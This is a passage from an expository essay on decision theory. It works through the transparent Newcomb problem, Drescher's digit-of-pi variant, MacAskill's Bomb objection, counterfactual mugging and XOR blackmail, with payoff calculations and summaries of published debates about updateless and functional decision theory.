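Updating first still has the drawback that its answer can depend on which predictor the agent faces. Under all three predictors, one-boxers find a full box 99% of the time and two-boxers 1% of the time. Even assigning policies at random in an experiment would not reveal which predictor was in use, so someone would have to find out how it works. An updateless agent and one that intervenes first don't need this information, because their figures are the same for all three predictors.

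### Imagining away the million

The obvious objection is that updating first discards what the agent knows best, which is that the box holds $1,000,000. With a self-belief of 50%, the agent values one-boxing at $990,010 and two-boxing at $11,000, but it will leave with either $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. Its figures are badly wrong as forecasts of what it will take home, and an onlooker who bet on them would lose money.

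Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the figures are not meant as forecasts. They compare the situations that an agent imagines while making a decision to notes on scratch paper, because the agent makes them from its beliefs but does not believe them. They answer a similar objection about the original problem, that Fiona should take both boxes because she is almost certain that she will one-box and so is about 99% sure that the closed box is full. They reply that for her to two-box, her decision procedure would have to produce a different output, and then the prediction would probably have been different too. She understands that no signal travels back in time from her choice to the predictor.

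If this is a good answer when Fiona is 99% sure that the million is there, it is unclear why it should fail when she sees the million, which makes her only slightly more confident. An agent that intervenes first does treat the two cases differently, because it conditions on what it has observed but not on what it expects. Someone who shares Fiona's view of the closed box would need a reason to give that distinction so much weight.

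Suppose the box is full because the predictor correctly read the agent as a one-boxer. Imagining that this agent takes both boxes also requires giving up one of three facts: that the box is full, that the predictor read the agent's procedure correctly, or that the agent's body does what its procedure outputs.

When a causal agent imagines a different act, it changes the act but not the output of its decision procedure, so it drops the assumption that its body does what the procedure outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336. An agent that intervenes before updating drops the assumption that the predictor is accurate, and an agent that updates before intervening drops the assumption that the box is full.

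Pearl's method holds fixed everything that is not downstream of the intervention. If the agent intervenes on its procedure's output, the contents of the box are downstream and the predictor's accuracy is not, so the method supports updating before intervening. Intervening first repeats the mistake about the bet on the coin. A causal theorist can accept this and still take both boxes, by holding that an agent should intervene on its physical act, which does not affect what is in the box. The disagreement is then about logical dependence and has little to do with updating.

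The two orders differ more sharply when the predictor is perfect. An agent that intervenes first cannot evaluate two-boxing, because no case with a full box remains once it has set its output to two-boxing. An agent that updates first can evaluate it if it gave itself some chance of one-boxing. It infers that the predictor was accurate, works out that the box would have been empty if its output had been to two-box, and leaves the thousand. *Decisions* reaches the same verdict by treating the visible million as proof that the agent will in fact one-box, so that two-boxing is only a hypothetical choice, which the predictor would have foreseen.

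Updating first differs from being updateless, though both lead to one-boxing here. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky remarks that the updateless theory seems to ignore every fact except which inputs the agent's computation has received. A timeless agent does learn from seeing a full box, since it revises its opinion of the predictor. It can leave the thousand without returning to the beliefs it held before looking, but only because it lets the box's contents vary when it imagines a different output.

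### A digit of pi

An agent that updates first must know which facts depend on its output and which are background facts. In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), Drescher showed how easily an agent can get this wrong. His predictor perfectly simulates the agent and computes a very distant digit of pi. The agent cannot work out the digit, so it assigns a 10% probability to its being zero. The predictor fills the box if exactly one of two things is true: the agent would one-box on seeing it full, or the digit is zero.

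The agent sees a full box. If it one-boxes, it can infer that the digit of pi is not zero, and if it two-boxes, it can infer that the digit is zero. Yudkowsky had told Drescher that one computation depends on another if supposing an output for the second lets you infer something new about the first. By that definition, the digit depends on the agent's choice. If the agent would also receive $1 billion if the digit were zero, it would take both boxes to make the digit zero, which is absurd.

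An agent that intervenes first makes this mistake. It values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,001,000. An agent that updates first and treats the digit as a background fact avoids it. The digit then works like the predictor's error in the earlier calculations, with an error rate of 10%. With a self-belief of 50%, seeing the full box leaves the chance of a zero at 10%, and the possible billion adds $100 million to the value of both options. Apart from that, one-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100, and two-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000, so the agent leaves the thousand. An updateless agent would get the same figures.

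It is hard to justify treating the digit as a background fact, because the agent's output is also a mathematical fact and the rule for filling the box treats the two alike. Yudkowsky agreed that this part of the theory was unfinished. In the discussion under Drescher's post, he proposed that when the agent's computation has already affected something physical, the agent should draw that effect as a separate node. The full box then has one arrow from the agent's output and another from the digit, so changing the output changes the box but not the digit. He admitted that the rule looked a bit ad hoc.

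In the rule's favour, he pointed out that it also handles another case. Suppose a reliable source has simulated you and another player in a prisoner's dilemma, and tells you that you will both make the same choice. The other player turns out to be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. An agent that relied on the reported match might cooperate in the hope that the paper would too. Under Yudkowsky's rule, each choice affects the source's report separately, so changing yours would change the report but not the paper's choice.

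Drescher objected to one version of the proposal, which treats mathematical facts that an agent learns from physical observation differently from those it learns by mathematical reasoning. The agent could keep its eyes closed and learn by mathematics what it would otherwise have seen in the box, using a proof about how the universe's laws and starting conditions unfold. Drescher also objected that deciding where the arrows go amounts to solving the whole problem of which facts to hold fixed and which to let vary.

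### No agreed theory of what would follow

Pearl's method gives a way to calculate the effects of an intervention once someone has drawn the graph. It does not specify which node an agent should intervene on. *Decision theory* lists at least three candidates, including the agent's "innards" and the abstract computation behind its choice. Pearl's work also gives no rules for drawing the arrows for a node that represents a computation.

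Yudkowsky gives a good argument that such a node has to exist. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, he imagines two calculators built on Earth to do the same sum and then sent to Mars and Venus. Someone could inspect every part of both machines before launch and still not know what they will display, yet expect the displays to match. In an ordinary causal graph, knowing all the common causes of two events should remove any correlation those causes produce. The correlation between the displays remains, so the graph needs another node for the unknown answer to the sum.

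It is much harder to work out what would be true if that node had a different value, because its value is logically necessary and, in classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If we suppose that a one-boxing procedure outputs "two-box", we can validly derive both that Box B is empty and that it is full. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a complete statement of FDT needs a theory in which only some of these conclusions follow. FDT also needs a measure of similarity between algorithms, since a predictor's model of an agent is rarely an exact copy. Levinstein and Soares leave both to future work. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, criticizes FDT partly for lacking any method for calculating these probabilities.

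Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians have no trouble reasoning about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also doesn't need a general theory, only answers to narrow questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change with the agent's output. This is a fair point about the plain transparent problem, where the predictor's rule makes the dependence clear, but it is less reassuring about Drescher's version, which adds only one digit of pi.

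They also consider a way around the problem. The agent could ask what would happen if it used a different procedure, instead of supposing that its own procedure had a different output. But the predictor has studied the agent's actual procedure, so for the comparison to be useful, the agent would have to imagine that the predictor had forecast the substitute's behaviour instead. That again means imagining that the actual procedure had a different output.

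Drescher suggested letting the agent choose which facts to hold fixed. It would consider various ways of evaluating its options, pick the one that leads to the best outcome, and repeat until its choice stopped changing. Yudkowsky objected that the agent needs some theory to judge which way is best, and that the result depends on where it starts. Suppose a causal agent begins this process at 7am. It adopts timeless reasoning for predictors who examine it after 7am, because its new way of thinking will cause them to fill the box, and so it leaves the thousand in those cases. It sees no such benefit with a predictor who examined it at 6am, so it keeps using CDT there and takes the thousand. Repeating the process doesn't change this combination.

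## A visibly empty box and a visible bomb

An agent who takes only Box B when it can see that the box is empty gets nothing, whereas one who leaves the thousand dollars beside a full box still gets a million. Whether any theory recommends taking only the empty box depends on the predictor's rule.

### Taking only an empty box

Under the full-box rule, one-boxing when the box is empty gains nothing, because the response to an empty box doesn't affect the prediction. Evidential, causal and functional agents all take the $1,000. An updateless agent that left it would lower its average payoff from $990,010 to $990,000.

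Under the empty-box rule, the predictor considers only how the agent would respond to an empty box. Evidential and causal agents still take both boxes. For an updateless agent, the best policy is to take only Box B if it is empty and both boxes if it is full, which averages $990,990, against $11,000 for always taking both. So when it finds Box B empty, it takes only that box and leaves the $1,000.

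On average, this costs much less than leaving the thousand beside a full box, though it looks worse because the agent leaves with nothing. Under the full-box rule, the updateless agent gives up $1,000 in the 99% of cases where the box is full, for an average cost of $990. Under the empty-box rule, it gives up $1,000 only in the 1% of cases where the predictor errs, for an average cost of $10.

In the discussion under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (Heighn, 2021), Nate Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, asked a critic, Said Achmiz, whether he would one-box on an empty box if the predictor were perfect. The question is hard only if the predictor rewards people who would do so. Under the empty-box rule, someone who would take only the empty box from a perfect predictor never sees an empty box.

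Achmiz asked how anyone could learn that a predictor was perfect. Suppose everyone who saw a full box took it alone, and everyone who saw an empty one took both boxes. A perfect predictor could produce that record, but so could people responding to what they see, without any prediction. Soares answered that people often predict each other correctly and for the right reasons, as when his girlfriend works out whether he will want dinner. An agent can therefore ask what it should do if the predictor is right, even if it isn't yet sure that the predictor is right.

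### An expectation that defeats itself

Logical dependence combined with updating gives no such firm answer. An agent that intervenes before it updates holds the empty box fixed and takes both boxes. An agent that updates first, following Pearl's method, uses the empty box to judge how likely it is that the predictor was accurate, then lets the contents vary with its output. Suppose, as before, that a single fault reverses whatever the predictor would otherwise have predicted, and that the agent would take both boxes if Box B were full.

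| | Output on an empty box: one-box | Output on an empty box: two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor accurate | box full, $1,001,000 | box empty, $1,000 |
| Predictor inaccurate | box empty, $0 | box full, $1,001,000 |

Let *A* be the probability that the predictor was accurate, given that the box is empty. Then:

One-boxing: *A* × $1,001,000

Two-boxing: *A* × $1,000 + (1 − *A*) × $1,001,000

One-boxing is worth more when *A* is above about 0.50025, the same threshold as for a full box. What has changed is how *A* depends on the agent's self-belief. Let *r* be the probability the agent gave, before looking, to one-boxing on an empty box. It could see an empty box because the predictor correctly expected it to two-box, which had probability 0.99 × (1 − *r*), or because the predictor misread a one-boxer, which had probability 0.01 × *r*. So:

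*A* = 0.99(1 − *r*) / (0.99(1 − *r*) + 0.01*r*)

| Self-belief *r* | *A* | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9999 | **$1,000,898** | $1,102 |
| 50% | 0.99 | **$990,990** | $11,000 |
| 90% | 0.917 | **$917,583** | $84,333 |
| 98% | 0.669 | **$669,588** | $332,081 |
| 99% | 0.5 | $500,500 | **$501,000** |
| 99.9% | 0.090 | $90,254 | **$910,836** |

An agent that was sure what it would do does the opposite when it sees the empty box. If it was sure it would two-box, it takes the empty box as proof that the predictor read it correctly. It reasons that the box would have been full if its output had been to one-box, so it one-boxes. If it was sure it would one-box, it takes the empty box as the predictor's mistake. It reasons that the same mistake would have filled the box for a two-boxer, so it two-boxes.

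With a full box, the agent preferred whichever option it expected to choose, but here it prefers the other one. The two options look equally good when the agent's confidence about its own choice is about 98.999%. The traveller fleeing Death has the same problem, since staying looks worse to him the more certain he is that he will stay.

An agent that learns from its own record would never settle on one choice. Suppose it starts with no idea what it will do and uses Laplace's rule of succession, by which something that has happened *k* times out of *n* has a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of happening next time. It one-boxes on the first 98 empty boxes it sees. Its probability of one-boxing is then 99/100, just over the threshold, so it takes both boxes the 99th time. That lowers the probability to 99/101, or about 98%, and it goes back to one-boxing.

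The agent could also choose at random, one-boxing with probability 98.999% when it sees an empty box. If the predictor is 99% accurate even about the result of the random choice, the agent gets about $981,180 on average, which is $9,810 less than the updateless agent gets.

The threshold rises to about 99.989% if the predictor instead has an independent chance of error for each possible output, and to about 99.999% if it sometimes gets stuck on "fill" or "leave empty". In both cases, an agent certain it will one-box still two-boxes, and one certain it will two-box still one-boxes. The updateless agent compares $990,990 with $11,000 regardless of what it expects itself to do or how the errors arise.

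### The Bomb case

The best-known objection to functional decision theory replaces the empty box with one that visibly contains a bomb. The philosopher William MacAskill published it in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) and called it Bomb.

The agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes Left will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, predicted the agent's choice by simulating it. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and otherwise left it empty. She errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never again face a choice that someone has predicted.

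The last detail prevents the agent from gaining anything later by being the kind of agent that takes Left. MacAskill argues that evidential and causal agents pay the $100, while FDT recommends Left. This is because if the agent's procedure output "Left", the simulation would have output "Left" too, the predictor would have put no bomb in Left, and the agent would have saved $100. Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted this kind of result in general terms. Their FDT agent, Fiona, chooses the act that does best in the situations she imagines, even if it does badly in the one she has observed.

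Many philosophers find the recommendation absurd. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, also holds that the rational choice is to take both transparent boxes. According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), he calls FDT's advice in cases like Bomb "insane".

Bomb has the structure of the empty-box rule:

| | Empty-box rule | Bomb |
|---|---|---|
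| What the agent sees | Box B is empty | Left contains a bomb |
| The costly response | one-box and get nothing | take Left and die |
| The safe response | two-box and get $1,000 | take Right and pay $100 |
| What a predictor does if it expects the costly response | fills Box B | leaves out the bomb |

An agent avoids seeing an empty Box B, or a bomb in Left, by being disposed to make the choice that would then leave it worse off. If it finds Box B full, it does best to switch and take both boxes, whereas if it finds no bomb in Left, it takes Left for free.

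### What the simulated agent saw

This comparison assumes that the predictor simulated the agent looking at a bomb, which the original description does not specify. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, pointed this out in a comment on MacAskill's post.

Suppose the simulated agent saw no bomb. It would take the free box, so the predictor would leave Left empty. A real agent who then found a bomb there would know that the predictor had made her one mistake in a trillion trillion. The agent's response to a bomb would not have affected the prediction, just as the response to an empty box does not affect it under the full-box rule. An updateless agent would therefore pay the $100, like everyone else, and the case would not be an objection to updateless reasoning.

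The note causes another difficulty. If the predictor forecasts what the agent will do after reading it, an agent could resolve to do the opposite of whatever the note predicts. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) points out that a predictor who always left such an agent a truthful note would always be wrong, so to keep her error rate at one in a trillion trillion she could almost never leave one. As with the earlier defiant agent, the solution is to specify which observation the prediction is about.

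*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* describes a version called Bomb\*, in which the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. This forecast doesn't require a simulation. In Bomb\*, an agent who takes Right spends hours cleaning up after a glitter bomb instead of paying $100. The objection is strongest on this reading of the prediction, so the calculations below use it but keep the original $100 fee.

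### How much the agent's life has to be worth

Let *L* be the value in dollars that the agent puts on its life. If its policy is to take Left on seeing a bomb, it meets a bomb only when the predictor errs, so the policy has an expected cost of *L* × 10⁻²⁴. If its policy is to take Right on seeing a bomb, it nearly always meets one, and the policy costs almost exactly $100. The updateless agent takes Left if

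*L* × 10⁻²⁴ < $100

which holds for any *L* below about $10²⁶. That is roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. For an agent that values its life at $10 million, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of a hundred-quadrillionth of a dollar.

The same agent would pay the fee if the predictor erred more often than about once in 100,000 predictions. The table shows how the threshold depends on the error rate:

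| The predictor errs | An updateless agent takes Left if it values its life below |
|---|---|
| once in 100 predictions | $9,900 |
| once in 10,000 | about $1 million |
| once in a million | about $100 million |
| once in a trillion trillion | about $10²⁶ |

So an updateless agent does not always accept a visible disaster for the sake of its policy. If the predictor were 99% accurate, as in the earlier examples, the agent would pay the $100 unless it valued its life at less than $10,000.

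It would also pay if it had even slight doubts about the set-up. Suppose that, before looking, it assigns probability *q* to the story being false and the bomb being in Left whatever anyone predicted. With a life valued at $10 million, taking Left is the better policy only if *q* is below one in 100,000. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT* makes this point, and Achmiz makes the related point that someone in this position should doubt reports of a dead predictor's accuracy before they doubt the bomb. No real person could be sure enough of the story to take Left on these grounds. But Bomb is a test of principle, and the agent has no such doubts by stipulation.

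Achmiz asks why he should put a finite price on his life. Heighn answers that every action carries some chance of death, so if the price were infinite, every option would have an infinite expected loss and the agent couldn't compare them.

Another commenter, under MacAskill's post, suspects that the example exploits people's poor intuitions about tiny chances of terrible outcomes. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, though they run greater risks every day. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor is 99% accurate, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average, far less than a policy of taking Right. The updateless agent therefore takes Left even when it sees the $1,000 fine there, though Right would cost only $100. This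 is less shocking than burning to death, but a critic can make the same complaint about it.

Updating also fails to solve Bomb if the agent updates before it intervenes on its own output. When it sees the bomb, it infers that the predictor was almost certainly accurate, so there would have been no bomb if its output had been "Left". If it values its life at $10 million, it takes Left unless it was already certain, to within about 10⁻¹⁹, that it would do so. Perversely, an agent that doubted it would have the nerve to take Left now takes it, while one that was absolutely certain of taking Left concludes that the predictor has erred and pays the $100. The agents that reliably pay are those that hold the bomb fixed while they compare their options, namely evidential and causal agents and the updateful FDT agents that MacDermott and colleagues define.

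### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill bases the objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which he thinks any plausible decision theory must respect. His argument has five premises:

1. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring, it should choose the act that brings it the most utility.
2. The agent in Bomb is certain that there is a bomb in Left.
3. It is certain that taking Left would kill it and that taking Right would cost it $100.
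4. It would much rather lose $100 than die.
5. FDT tells it to take Left.

The first four premises imply that the agent should take Right, and adding the fifth implies that FDT gives the wrong advice. Dai's question about the simulation shows that the fifth premise is false on one reading of the story, but it is true in Bomb\*. The fourth is hard to dispute, so the argument depends on whether the agent is really certain and whether the principle is true.

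#### Whether the agent is certain

Many philosophers hold that a careful reasoner should never be completely certain of anything about the physical world. MacAskill answers first that an agent gives probability 1 to any proposition in its evidence, so whether it can be certain depends on what counts as evidence. He also answers that one could write a similar principle for agents who are nearly certain. The second answer seems sufficient. An agent that judged its acts by what it sees, and valued its life at $10 million, would take Left only if it thought there was less than a one in 100,000 chance that the bomb was real. The updateless agent would take Left even if it were completely certain that the bomb was real.

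A more interesting reply is that the agent can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. *Critiques of FDT* compares Bomb to waking up in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss. A box in the room holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average, and asking what to do if the coin landed tails doesn't help, because the person doesn't know how it landed. Similarly, an agent who sees the bomb doesn't know that taking Left will burn it to death, because it may be the simulation, in which case taking Left keeps the bomb out of the real box.

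A causal agent that cares about its real counterpart has far less reason to take Left in Bomb than to leave the thousand when it sees a full box. With the full box, it left the thousand if it gave even a 0.1% chance to being the simulation. In Bomb, taking Left saves the real agent only $100 if the chooser is the simulation, but kills the chooser if it is the real agent. If the agent values a life at $10 million and its credence is fixed, it has to be more than 99.999% sure that it is the simulation before it takes Left.

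Stuart Armstrong, commenting on MacAskill's post, argues that the agent would be almost certain that it is a simulation. This holds for an agent that would take Left, since its real counterpart almost never sees a bomb. But an agent that would take Right sees a bomb both in simulation and in reality, so it should consider the two about equally likely and pay the $100. The argument therefore supports whichever choice the agent is already disposed to make.

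The reply also fails if no simulation is conscious. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, stipulates that the simulated algorithm has no experiences. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT* suggests a predictor who deduces the choice by analysing the agent's brain. In either case, FDT still seems to recommend Left, but the agent has no particular reason to think that it is a simulation. So the reply may give some agents another reason to take Left, but it doesn't explain why FDT recommends it.

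Dai thinks that one version of the objection succeeds against updateless theories. Suppose the simulation sees a bomb and the agent is selfish, in that it cares only about whichever copy it is. Such an agent should decide as if it were real, as it should in front of a full box, and take Right. Dai's theory cannot produce this answer because it defines preferences over whole histories of the world, with no marker for "me", and so treats all copies alike. He considers this a problem for applying the theory to people, who may well have selfish values of this kind, but not for designing an AI, which need not have them. Another commenter objected that even a selfish person would want to bind themselves to Left before opening their eyes. Dai agreed, but said that someone who had not done so could still reasonably take Right.

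#### Whether the principle is true

Defenders of updateless choice usually reject the first premise. Guaranteed Payoffs requires two-boxing in the transparent Newcomb problem when the box is full, because an agent who sees the full box is certain that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,001,000. Anyone who one-boxes here has already rejected the principle before considering Bomb. Bomb makes the consequences of rejecting it vivid, and some may decide that those consequences are unacceptable.

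Vaniver, who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, argues in a comment on MacAskill's post that Guaranteed Payoffs is costly in ordinary dealings too. In Vaniver's example, a good predictor offers to bet $2 against the agent's $1 on a fair coin. Nobody can force the loser to pay, and the predictor will pay only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent that would pay averages $0.50 per bet. An agent that follows Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after losing, because it would then be certain that paying loses $1 and gains nothing. The predictor therefore never pays this agent, which averages $0.

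MacAskill replies that we shouldn't judge acts by the agent's earlier probabilities. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tried both and preferred hummus. By his earlier beliefs, he should still choose avocado, which is plainly wrong. Abram Demski, another defender of updateless theories, answers that we should use the earlier beliefs to evaluate policies. If MacAskill was 60% confident that he preferred avocado, the policy of always choosing avocado satisfies him 60% of the time, but the policy of choosing whichever sandwich he turns out to like satisfies him every time. Demski is right about the sandwiches, where the agent's response doesn't influence what it observes. In Bomb it does, so the example doesn't settle what to do there.

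### The agent in the rare case

The most common defence of taking Left is that agents who would do so almost never face the bomb. Heighn points out that they survive and keep their $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. Vaniver compares the critics to people who call the passengers of a crashed plane foolish for boarding it. Demski adds that a decision problem should describe how agents get into it, and that agents should be judged by the probabilities in that description. By that standard, taking Left is an extremely good bet, even for an agent that dies as a result.

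Achmiz replies repeatedly that the agent facing the bomb is in that rare case. He accepts that Left would be a sensible gamble if the boxes were closed and the agent found out only afterwards what it had taken, but the boxes are open. The passengers on the plane did not know that it would crash, whereas the agent knows about the bomb and can still pay $100 to live. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that the rarity of the case is irrelevant, because a theory of rational choice has to give the right answer in every case.

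Achmiz proposes a different policy: take Left unless there is a bomb in it. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, this is the best policy available and costs nothing. In Bomb\*, the predictor would foresee that the agent would take Right on seeing a bomb, so she would nearly always put one there and the agent would nearly always pay $100. As Heighn observes, someone who would take Left is extremely unlikely to see a bomb, while someone who would take Right is almost certain to see one. Achmiz can reply that paying $100 almost every time is still better than knowingly burning to death once. But that is a judgement about the value of a life, and the updateless agent makes the same comparison but reaches a different conclusion, because it multiplies the death by its probability.

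Soares goes further and denies that the story properly describes the agent's situation. He divides it into two cases. In two out of a trillion trillion instances, the predictor is stumped and guesses at random, so she is wrong once in a trillion trillion. The agent should obviously avoid the bomb in those instances. In all the others the predictor is accurate, and the story is false for an agent that would take Left, since an accurate predictor would not have put a bomb there. Someone who tells such an agent "you see a bomb" is therefore almost certainly mistaken.

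He compares this to choosing one action for a game picked at random from three. The actions "low", "middle" and "high" pay $5, $4 and $0 in one game, $0, $4 and $5 in another, and $5, $4 and $5 in the third. "Middle" isn't the best action in any of the games, but it is the best choice for someone who doesn't know which game they are playing, because it averages $4 and the other two average $3.33. It would be unfair to call that person a fool after revealing the game.

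Achmiz replies that the story contains no contradiction. It describes a fallible predictor who has made a mistake, and the agent, unlike the player in Soares's example, can see which game it is in. Achmiz seems right about this. An event with a one in a trillion trillion chance can still happen, and an agent who is determined to take Left and sees a bomb there has excellent evidence that the predictor has failed. Soares explains why the agent should give that case very little weight when choosing a policy, but not why it should still do so once it is in that case, which is what the two sides disagree about.

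Heighn's own position shows how hard the defence is to state. He says Left is the correct decision, but also that if he faced the bomb he would take Right, because the predictor's accurate model of him would already have taken Right. Achmiz finds this contradictory. At the least, it does not defend taking Left in front of a bomb, since it assumes that this will not happen.

In another example from Bentham's Bulldog, a predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes a person only if he predicts that, thirty years later, they will painfully cut off their own leg for no further benefit. He is 99.9% accurate, so 99.9% of the people who would cut off a leg wake up, and the policy requires all of them to do it. The sacrifice is the normal result of the policy, as it is when an agent leaves the thousand beside a full box. A defender has to say that the agent should do what the best policy requires even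 after it has received all the benefits, and cannot add that this will rarely happen.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* tries to make such acts easier to understand by treating them as kept promises. People can resolve to get up early and then do so because they resolved to, even though they no longer want to. They could also resolve, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Someone who had made this resolution and then met the bomb would take Left out of loyalty to their earlier self, and wouldn't need to believe that this was rational or could change the past. The post leaves open whether a person could go through with it.

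MacAskill could accept much of this. He suggests evaluating acts and characters separately by their causal effects, so the best kind of person to be may sometimes perform acts that are not the best. By causal standards, though, a commitment is worth making only before the prediction, and the predictor in Bomb is long dead. An agent that first thinks of committing itself after her death should acquire a character that takes Right.

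## Counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail as tests of the two features

With visible boxes, the predictor's forecast determines both what the agent sees and what it can win, which makes it hard to separate the effects of updatelessness and logical dependence. Counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail help to separate them. In counterfactual mugging, what the agent sees depends only on a coin. In XOR blackmail, what the agent sees depends on a forecast of its choice, but the large loss it fears does not depend on that forecast.

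### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes an honest predictor, Omega, that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains all this and asks for the money. The agent had no warning of the game and will never meet Omega again. Nesov adds that the coin is deterministic, so the agent can't count on a copy of itself in another branch of the universe receiving the $10,000.

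An updateless agent compares its two policies using the probabilities from before the toss:

Pay after tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse after tails: $0

It therefore hands over the $100. If Omega were only 99% accurate, the expected value would be $4,900 for a policy of paying and $50 for a policy of refusing, and paying is better whenever Omega's accuracy exceeds 50.5%. Updateless EDT and FDT both pay, and so does updateless CDT if the agent's policy helped cause the prediction.

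Evidential and causal agents refuse. They know that the coin landed tails, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

Adding logical dependence doesn't change this. Suppose an updateful agent's graph has an arrow from its output, when asked for the money, to Omega's prediction. If the agent intervenes first, setting the output to "pay" makes Omega predict payment, but conditioning on tails then removes every case in which Omega rewards that prediction. If the agent updates first, it learns that the coin landed tails and holds that fixed, because the coin doesn't depend on its output. Either way it compares −$100 with $0 and refuses, whatever it expected itself to do.

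Updating first helped with the full box because the box's contents depended on the agent's output. No output would have made the coin land heads, so an agent that updates on the coin's result has no way to get the $10,000.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* agrees that CDT and EDT refuse and that updateless decision theory pays, but says that timeless decision theory's answer is undefined. If a timeless agent updates first and treats the coin as a background fact, it refuses. A participant in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a 2021 discussion that included the researcher Scott Garrabrant, also holds that the timeless theory gets this problem wrong and that an updateless FDT would get it right, and adds that updateful FDT is basically the timeless theory. When the agent sees a full box, whether those two theories match depends on the order in which updateful FDT updates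 and intervenes, but in counterfactual mugging the order makes no difference.

#### Two ways for an updateful agent to pay

According to the LessWrong Wiki, Yudkowsky has argued that an agent should pay if the game is repeated, because paying improves its chance of getting $10,000 in the next round. A reputation for paying is worth $4,950 per round, so a causal agent would also pay to secure that reputation for even one more round. Nesov rules this out by specifying that the offer is made only once.

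The verdict also changes if the agent might be a simulation. Suppose Omega simulates the agent only if the coin lands heads, and predicts its choice by telling the simulated agent "tails". An agent that hears "tails" is then equally likely to be simulated or real. For a causal agent that cares about its real counterpart, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same value that the updateless agent calculates. The causal agent still uses its observation, but it can no longer infer from hearing "tails" how the real coin landed.

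#### Whether to hand over the money

Nesov points out that an agent who knew of the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay. Without warning, it can rely only on its own reasoning. One commenter on the post suggests imagining that the coin landed heads instead, and Omega tells you it would have given you $10,000 if you were the sort of person who pays. You would then wish that you were. The commenter concludes that, since heads and tails were equally likely, you should want to be that sort of person, which means paying when asked. Another commenter replies that the two outcomes are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed.

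This resembles the dispute over Bomb, except that the losing case is no longer rare. A defender of taking Left could say that agents with that policy almost never meet the bomb. An agent who pays Omega loses $100 in half of all cases and gets nothing in return in those cases, though losing $100 is less serious than dying.

A third commenter offers a more everyday version. While you are out, your neighbour Bob spends $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets in a draw for $10,000. The ticket loses, and Bob asks you for the $100. Most people would feel they owed it to him, and the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. But Bob is a friend whose goodwill will be useful to you later, and nothing in the story suggests that he would have kept the winnings if he had thought you wouldn't repay him. The feeling that you should pay Bob may come from the friendship, so it is weak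 evidence about whether to pay Omega.

One objection specific to updateless agents involves another being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. An agent that updates can ignore No-mega once Omega has appeared, but an updateless agent has to choose its policy using the probabilities it had before it knew which of them it would meet. A policy of paying gains $4,950 on average if Omega comes and forgoes $10,000 if No-mega comes, so it is better only if No-mega was less than about half as likely as Omega. A commenter replies that some other being might reward people who would pay Omega, and that this being is about as likely as No-mega, so the two cancel out. That is plausible, but the updateless agent's choice then depends on its opinions about beings it has never met.

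### XOR blackmail

In counterfactual mugging the observation is independent of the agent, whereas in XOR blackmail it depends on the agent. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) published the problem as "Evidential Blackmail" in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, and Yudkowsky and Soares gave it its usual form.

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. He sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these is true:

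- The house has no termites, and she would pay.
- The house has termites, and she would not pay.

The letter explains all this and asks for $1,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the predictor never errs. The possible results are:

| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | no letter, −$1,000,000 | letter, −$1,000,000 |
| No termites | letter, −$1,000 | no letter, $0 |

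#### Why the evidential agent pays

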